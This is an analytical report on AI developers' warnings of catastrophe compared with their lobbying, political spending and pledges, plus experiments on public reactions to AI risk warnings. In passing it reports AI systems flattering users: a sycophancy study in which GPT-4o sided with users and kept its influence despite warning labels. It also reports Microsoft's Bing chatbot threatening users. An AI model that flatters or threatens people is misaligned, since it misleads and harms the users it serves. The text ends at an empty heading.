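In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. Delaying the listing would have been a costly signal if OpenAI had needed the money. But it was raising new private investment in November, and the stock market had been turbulent for months, so it may have had other reasons to wait.

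### Six per cent

A company can also show concern through the share of computing power it routinely gives to safety work. In September, Anthropic said that safety work had used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July, Hindustan Times reports. Critics could fairly ask why the share was not larger, given that Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent.

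The figure is hard to interpret because it covers only one week and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. It also leaves out salaries, so it may understate safety research, some of which needs many people and few chips. On the other hand, it is a share of research computing only. If, hypothetically, research used half of Anthropic's computing power and customers used the rest, safety research would account for 3 per cent of the total. Some of that work would also pay for itself, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.

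The figure therefore doesn't show much of a sacrifice. Publishing it was at least candid, because it makes Anthropic look less devoted to safety than its reputation suggests. The company was vaguer in its draft share prospectus. According to Hindustan Times, it called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear and gave no figure.

The same document helps explain why a long pause would be expensive. Anthropic told investors that new models increase customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that an overlapping series of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, 16 days after Amodei called for a slower pace and six days after its previous model.

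### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that promise and relied on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

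Anthropic's original promise to pause training was closer to a costly signal than any speech about extinction, but the company suffered no obvious loss when it backed down. It raised $30 billion the same month, and investors may even have preferred a company that would not stop work while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic's reasoning can be sincere. Suppose every laboratory wants all of them to slow down, but each thinks the worst outcome is to slow down alone while less careful rivals pull ahead. Each would then refuse to pause by itself and ask the others to join it. Anthropic did this by dropping the pledge in February and calling for a coordinated slowdown in September. But a laboratory that cared only about its market position would do the same, so the change is weak evidence about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

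The removal of Anthropic's pledge is much stronger evidence about the value of voluntary promises. Anthropic wrote the pledge, decided when it had become too burdensome and removed it, and no outsider had the power to object. The replacement is also harder to break, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

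## What developers lobbied for and against

The rules a developer asks lawmakers to impose on it are a better guide to its intentions than a speech, because it can't withdraw a law the way Anthropic withdrew a voluntary pledge. Lobbying also produces letters, consultation responses and election filings, which anyone can compare with the developer's warnings.

American lobbying disclosures are the least helpful of these records because a company has to name only the subjects and bills it lobbied on, not which side it took. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

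### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high risk. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials to discuss the draft. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems, which have many uses, as high risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on that record and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022, both of which Perrigo obtained through a freedom of information request.

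OpenAI argued in the white paper that its language model GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or pictures a person might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. OpenAI had a plausible safety reason for another request, which was to let developers fix a dangerous system quickly without waiting for officials to assess the change.

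The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead it gave "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI supported the new category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI did get what it asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have changed the outcome.

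Altman spent the weeks before that vote touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. In London he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

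A person could consistently fear superhuman AI and think that GPT-3, which mostly wrote passable prose, did not need strict rules. That defence works for the 2022 white paper, but the same position also fits the strategy Bristow and colleagues described, of welcoming rules only for future systems. The arguments Perrigo quotes are about how useful OpenAI's products are and how good its safeguards are, not about extinction.

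### From licences to relief from state laws

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for much stricter regulation than the EU had proposed. He wanted a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". Later that month OpenAI added that models below a high threshold of capability should not need licences or audits. This exemption would have covered start-ups that stayed small, but not one trying to catch up with OpenAI.

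By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for lighter rules. The Trump administration had invited suggestions for a national AI action plan, and OpenAI proposed that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for preemption, meaning a national law that blocks states from making their own rules on the same subject. Anthropic put more emphasis on government testing of AI models for threats to national security. In his testimony to Congress two months later, Altman called a requirement for government approval "disastrous".

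OpenAI warned the administration about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", while Google described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. Abiri (2025) quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks giving it up is a mistake because the resulting lead is short. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, whereas a country may go without the abandoned protections for much longer.

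He may underestimate the value of a few months' lead if AI begins to speed up its own development. But his examples show that the companies appealed to fear of China when they wanted fewer rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that without it the United States would lose to China. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt and proposing a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A developer that wanted as little regulation as possible would have welcomed the ban, particularly since no strong federal law existed to replace the state ones.

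### State bills

The most revealing fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Musk supported it. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including removing a proposed agency and penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic therefore weakened the bill but also made it easier to pass, and people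 who disliked the changes had reason to doubt how much the company wanted binding rules.

Opponents of the bill mainly argued that nobody had shown the danger to be real. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models only by their size and cost, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous.

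In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell placed Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, blanked out the subjects, and invited readers to guess which was which. They value evidence, but they argue that governments which demand too much of it before acting may never get it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would have produced some of the missing evidence.

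Arguments that sound like the tobacco industry's can still be right, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes them as an industry ally. But some of the people making them had a stake in the industry. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies, argued that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only when they understood what new risks AI added.

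In California, companies that wanted to defeat regulation benefited when lawmakers doubted the warnings of catastrophe. OpenAI had helped spread those warnings, but it was now on the same side as people who dismissed them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required disclosure. Large developers had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the bill protected whistleblowers. The main duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In August 2025, OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or an agreement with federal testers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Newsom signed it at the end of that month, and Meta then called it a positive step.

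Illinois used the same $500 million revenue threshold in SB 315 in 2026. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, covered the inspection of AI companies. Under SB 813, state-approved private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits by injured people. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards, which would address part of Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to work for the company they inspect. Because SB 813 offers developers legal protection in return for inspection, a developer's support for AB 1405 would be better evidence that it wanted real scrutiny.

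### National rules and a voluntary accord

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, two weeks after outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September its president, Greg Brockman, and executives from five other companies signed Donald Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

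Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it. Nvidia's head has compared AI to a microwave oven, so a company clearly doesn't need much fear of catastrophe to sign.

OpenAI's call for a mandatory law committed it to more, but how much more depends on the details, because a weak national law that overrode state laws could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. Those details matter more because Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In October, Reuters counted at least 48 congressional races in which the fund was spending money.

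OpenAI said that the donation was personal, and Brockman has written that people can be in favour of AI without being against regulation. The distinction between his donation and the company's position matters legally but is politically weak, since he also signed the accord on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI's staff seem to have found it unconvincing too. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes a message, reported by the New York Times, in which Brockman told employees that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. He had been expected to give another $25 million.

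### Rival political funds

Leading the Future began in August 2025, and its opponents started the Public First network a few months later. Both are built around super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework with light rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
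| Raised by late September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million combined; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the amounts raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results. Leading the Future's better success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

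Anthropic promised its first $20 million in February 2026, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The condition may have had limited effect, because a group that receives $20 million for research and advertising on policy can save its other donors' money for campaigns.

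The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind his state's AI safety law, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. His defeat may also have hurt Leading the Future, since it mobilised advocates of AI safety and led to the protests by OpenAI's staff. By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general election races, according to Sledge.

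Leading the Future tried to avoid the subject of AI and ran ads about the economy and immigration instead. It borrowed this method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had found in 2024 that it could help friendly candidates by running ads on issues voters already cared about. Its affiliated nonprofit was more open about its aims. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the nonprofit opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for preemption.

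Some of the money had little effect on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs, which focused on state politics, but took back $25 million during the summer in refunds that a company spokesperson called "adjustments".

### The companies compared

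The table compares each company's public warnings with what the company or its leader did about regulation. Positions differ within some companies. A company that was silent on a bill was not necessarily neutral, because its trade association may have lobbied on its behalf.

| Company | Warnings of catastrophe | SB 1047, 2024 | Positions in 2025 | Money in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
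| OpenAI | Strong until 2023, then milder | Opposed | Asked for relief from state laws | $25 million from its president and his wife to Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Regular | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed the ten-year ban on state rules and endorsed SB 53 | About $40 million to Public First, at least partly barred from election use |
| Google | Regular from DeepMind's leaders, rare from the parent company's | Opposed | Asked for preemption | Donations to both parties through its corporate committee |
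| Meta | Rare | Opposed | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice; praised SB 53 once it was law | $65 million to its own super PACs, of which it took back $25 million |
| xAI | From Elon Musk personally | Supported by Musk | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code | More than $445 million from Musk, on many issues besides AI |

Of these companies, only Anthropic both warned regularly of catastrophe and repeatedly supported binding rules. Musk did something similar in 2024, but neither his record nor xAI's is as consistent. Leaders at OpenAI and Google warned of catastrophe, but both companies opposed the one bill designed to prevent it. Meta rarely warned of catastrophe and resisted regulation, so its lobbying was consistent with its public statements.

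A company could oppose SB 1047 and still be sincere in its warnings, because it might think the bill would do little about the danger. Some opponents really did prefer federal rules. This defence is weaker for OpenAI, which didn't campaign for a strict federal law in the following year.

### Did extinction talk weaken Europe's rules?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings themselves helped the industry avoid regulation. He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies talked about dangers in the distant future. In his view, this made present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and made the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology.

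His evidence is a sequence of events. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. The two open letters on extreme risks appeared in the spring of 2023. In a speech that September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the sentence on extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules American companies had adopted. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

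The speech is good evidence that the risk of extinction had reached the top of the political agenda in Europe. The dates weaken the rest of the causal argument. OpenAI lobbied against the high-risk label in June and September 2022, before either letter existed, and it used other arguments. The letters could still have helped OpenAI when Parliament voted in June 2023, but they would have been an odd choice for that purpose. The Future of Life Institute, which published the first letter, was campaigning for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign that letter.

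In the autumn of 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct to protect European companies. France's Mistral, which had not warned of catastrophe, lobbied on the same side. The attempt failed, and the law that negotiators agreed in December kept its rules on present harms, such as biased hiring software, and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. If talk of extinction affected the law, it probably made it stricter.

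The largest retreat came much later. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital laws, and Reuters (2026) reported a provisional deal to weaken it in May 2026. The changes postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which deal mainly with present harms, as Kayser-Bril's theory would predict. But the Commission said the changes were needed to cut costs and compete with America and China, and it proposed them more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

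Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan, and thinks company leaders more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. That is a sensible explanation, but it makes it harder to test whether the story affected regulation. His comparison with Musk's hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport tube, has a similar difficulty. Kayser-Bril says that Musk promoted it in 2013 to derail California's high-speed railway, yet work on the railway began in 2015. Documents like those Perrigo obtained might settle the question for AI if they showed that officials gave up a rule on present harms because they were worried about extinction.

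American politicians have also used the warnings against the companies. After winning re-election in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology leaders "build bunkers" while warning that their creation could cause human extinction. Abiri, who wants stronger regulation, organised his article around the short-, medium- and long-term dangers that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. Both men treated the warnings as a reason for stricter rules, though neither example shows how the warnings affected legislation overall.

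### How researchers study industry influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

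Doom warnings could work through agenda-setting, so the study makes the critics' theory more plausible. It can't show that the theory is true, because it records only what 17 people believed and had observed, and the number who mentioned a channel doesn't measure its effect on any law. These experts worried mainly about too little regulation, whereas Sacks and Andreessen fear that capture will produce too much.

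In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued that companies can use safety techniques to avoid or reshape regulation. If a developer designs the tests for dangerous behaviour and lawmakers adopt those tests as the standard, the developer has helped to decide what counts as safe. OpenAI's white paper fits this description well, since it presented the company's own precautions as a reason not to call its systems high risk. Yew and Judge analysed how the technique can work but did not measure how often it succeeds. They also focused more on technical safety work than on predictions of extinction, and a company could use the technique without frightening anybody.

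The largest of the three studies examined companies' public submissions. American agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, and critics suspect that companies overwhelm them with technical material they can't check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They began with 13,698 comments, removed short ones and those from mass campaigns, among others, and kept 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked the results against a sample labelled by hand.

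In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, but many comments from other groups also cited their own work, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

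Companies can also meet officials privately, as OpenAI did in Brussels, and fund campaigns. They may leave the detailed work to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study grouped all businesses together, so it can't show how frontier developers behaved, and it counted sources without measuring whether they persuaded regulators. Its findings do make one simple form of capture less likely, in which industry wins by overwhelming an agency with citations.

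Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule suiting an industry does not prove that the industry captured the regulator, since the regulator might have chosen the same rule for its own reasons. The same caution applies to OpenAI's success in Brussels and to any advantage Anthropic gained from SB 53.

### Two opposite charges of capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

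Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because many were its customers. He also said Anthropic preferred a single national standard to separate state laws, and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one.

The exemption is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups with paperwork. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 are too, because a company that wanted a high barrier would have left the bill as strict as possible. Sacks's best argument is that a small firm may struggle to comply if twenty states pass different rules. It would have little to follow if every state copied California's exemption, but states can also regulate AI without such an exemption. Dickinson argues that updating rules is so slow and legally risky for agencies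 that even a sensible rule can outlast the technology it was written for.

Amodei's reply doesn't answer a milder form of the charge. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy and test results when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new work from it and more from competitors that published less. But Anthropic also gave up some freedom, because it can't drop its duties under SB 53 the way it later dropped its promise to pause training.

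The other charge is that companies warn loudly and then resist binding rules. Leufer made it against OpenAI in 2023. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, made it again in October 2026, when he accused industry leaders of wanting to "pay lip service to regulation".

Supporting a costly rule suggests that a company wants to block rivals, while trying to defeat it suggests that the company resists regulation. A critic can consistently believe the first charge about Anthropic and the second about OpenAI, but can't treat Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as proof of the same strategy.

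The second charge, lip service, fits OpenAI best. In 2023 the company called for licences in Washington while it benefited from a lighter law in Brussels, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047. The charge fits less well in 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from state laws but had mostly stopped talking about extinction. Its 2023 licensing proposal is also the clearest example of the first charge, since licences are a classic barrier to entry, but the company did not follow it with a sustained campaign. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory rules will be easier to judge once Congress considers a specific bill. If the company supports a bill that has real penalties and does not override stricter state laws, that would count heavily against the charge of lip service.

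Google partly fits the second charge, because the people at DeepMind who warned of catastrophe did not direct the parent company's lobbying. Anthropic fits neither charge well, though it comes closer to the first. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pushed for light regulation without warning of doom, and Andreessen ridiculed the people who did. This counts against the claim that companies warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation, because the firms that fought regulation hardest mostly told lawmakers that there was no catastrophe to fear.

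## Experiments on people who hear AI warnings

Dates and lobbying records can't show how a warning changes people's minds. ChatGPT, for example, could have caused both the talk of extinction and the investment boom, as Swoboda and colleagues pointed out. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears the warning. If a computer randomly picks half of 2,000 participants to read one, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of ChatGPT users, engineers and pessimists. Any difference in their answers then comes from either the warning or luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large.

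A Harvard survey illustrates the weakness of studies without a comparison group. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at the university based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

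Attendees may have found the arguments persuasive or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They had also chosen to attend, and were already far more worried than most people. The median exaggerates the change, since 61 per cent gave the same answer both times and the average rose by only six points.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The best experimental test of the distraction hypothesis is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

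Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms, and another about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

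| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
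| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously, but Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards.

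The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier results, found a slight rise. Its reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future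 Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments provide much less evidence about advertising. "Capability" here means the ability to cause harm, and someone can think AI is more dangerous without thinking it is any better at writing software. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, which is a closer test of the marketing theory, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results. They have published their data, so another researcher could check.

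### Limited attention

A participant in an experiment can give every risk the highest rating, but a newspaper has limited space. If an editor runs ten AI stories a month and gives three to extinction, three fewer can cover present harms, even if readers stay just as worried about them. Committee hearings and foundation grants are limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions, funding and regulators.

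The participants also read only five headlines, once, and nobody knows whether hundreds of headlines over several years would have the same effect. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had distracted everyone equally from present harms, comparing the groups would not show it. It can't have distracted people much, though, since the control group still rated present harms as the more likely danger.

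### Extinction as a rallying cry

Companies that warn of catastrophe risk provoking the public into demanding strict laws or a ban. A test of campaign messages suggests that talk of extinction is not very effective at provoking such demands. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 people 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

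Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last of the six themes overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and several of his co-authors work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger AI policy, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. But they had already argued on psychological grounds that these messages would fail, partly because people avoid reminders of death. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still move many people. Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower the theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

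Search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the time of the one-sentence statement in May 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. This evidence is again only a chronology, so it is weaker than the message test.

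If the result holds up, warnings of extinction are less risky for a company than they look, because they may impress people without moving them to act. Warnings about jobs are riskier because, although they may appeal to employers, jobs were the theme most likely to mobilise the public. The message test included no questions about buying an AI product, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Warning labels on chatbots

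Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured trust and intended use after a different kind of warning, a label on the chatbot itself. Their paper, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, is about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

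The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two specific warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. They also reduced people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.15. These effects are small. Even with the largest, 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot's morals less than one who didn't about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect.

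The warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but it influenced them just as much. They were no less likely to believe they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this continued influence. Surveys about AI companies could have the same problem, since customers may say they distrust a company but keep paying for its products.

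Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from a longer warning in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They showed most of their 500 American participants a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information, and asked them to judge how important each card was and write down their thoughts. The rest saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

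Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the small notice and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Zhou and colleagues also found that the cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. Few customers will study a set of cards about a product's faults, so the cards' effect probably overstates what an ordinary label could do.

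Both experiments count against the idea that people automatically reward a product for honesty about its faults. But a label on a chatbot is very different from a chief executive's prediction of catastrophe. The label describes a fault in the product people are using, and they can avoid the harm by closing the window. The prediction usually concerns a future system that might kill people whether or not they subscribed, so cancelling wouldn't make a customer safer. It also suggests that the technology is powerful, and it reaches investors, officials and job applicants who may never use the chatbot. The experiments therefore show what a company can lose by admitting ordinary faults, but not whether it gains or loses by predicting catastrophe.

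### Violent films and forbidden albums

Older research on films and music offers some support for the idea that a warning can attract people. In *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, Wren summarises three experiments on warning labels for violent television that Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996. Labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong in people who dislike being told what to do. A label that added "viewer discretion is advised" raised interest more than one that said only that the film contained some violence.

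Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect, and its size depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Bushman and Stack described 12 invented films in a paragraph each and printed the warnings in capital letters between asterisks. A later overview gives their sample as 360 college students, though that may cover only one of the three experiments. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, thought the effect might have come from putting such prominent warnings beside such brief descriptions. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs and games, with or without the usual small symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive.

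A 1992 American experiment, which also used real covers, found that a parental advisory label made music albums less attractive to children aged 11 to 15. A 2003 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, found an average effect of 0.25 among males and almost none among females. The effect grew until about age 22 and then declined, and most people who buy software for companies or invest in start-ups are well past that age.

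The mechanism doesn't fit AI warnings very well either. In Bushman and Stack's third experiment, a purely informative label raised viewers' interest less than one that also hinted at what they should do, which suggests that people were reacting against advice. But critics of AI doom warnings think these warnings inform people about the product's power, and Amodei doesn't advise anyone to avoid Claude.

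The research applies better to models that a company holds back. Gosselt and colleagues describe commodity theory, the idea that people value a product more if it is unavailable or hard to get. In one experiment, students who heard that a rock album was the only one "declared legally obscene in Great Britain" ranked it as more attractive than other students did. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to selected organisations is much closer to this than a speech about extinction is. But the students judged the album from a list of titles, while a company buying an AI model can usually test it first.

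### Admitting the other side

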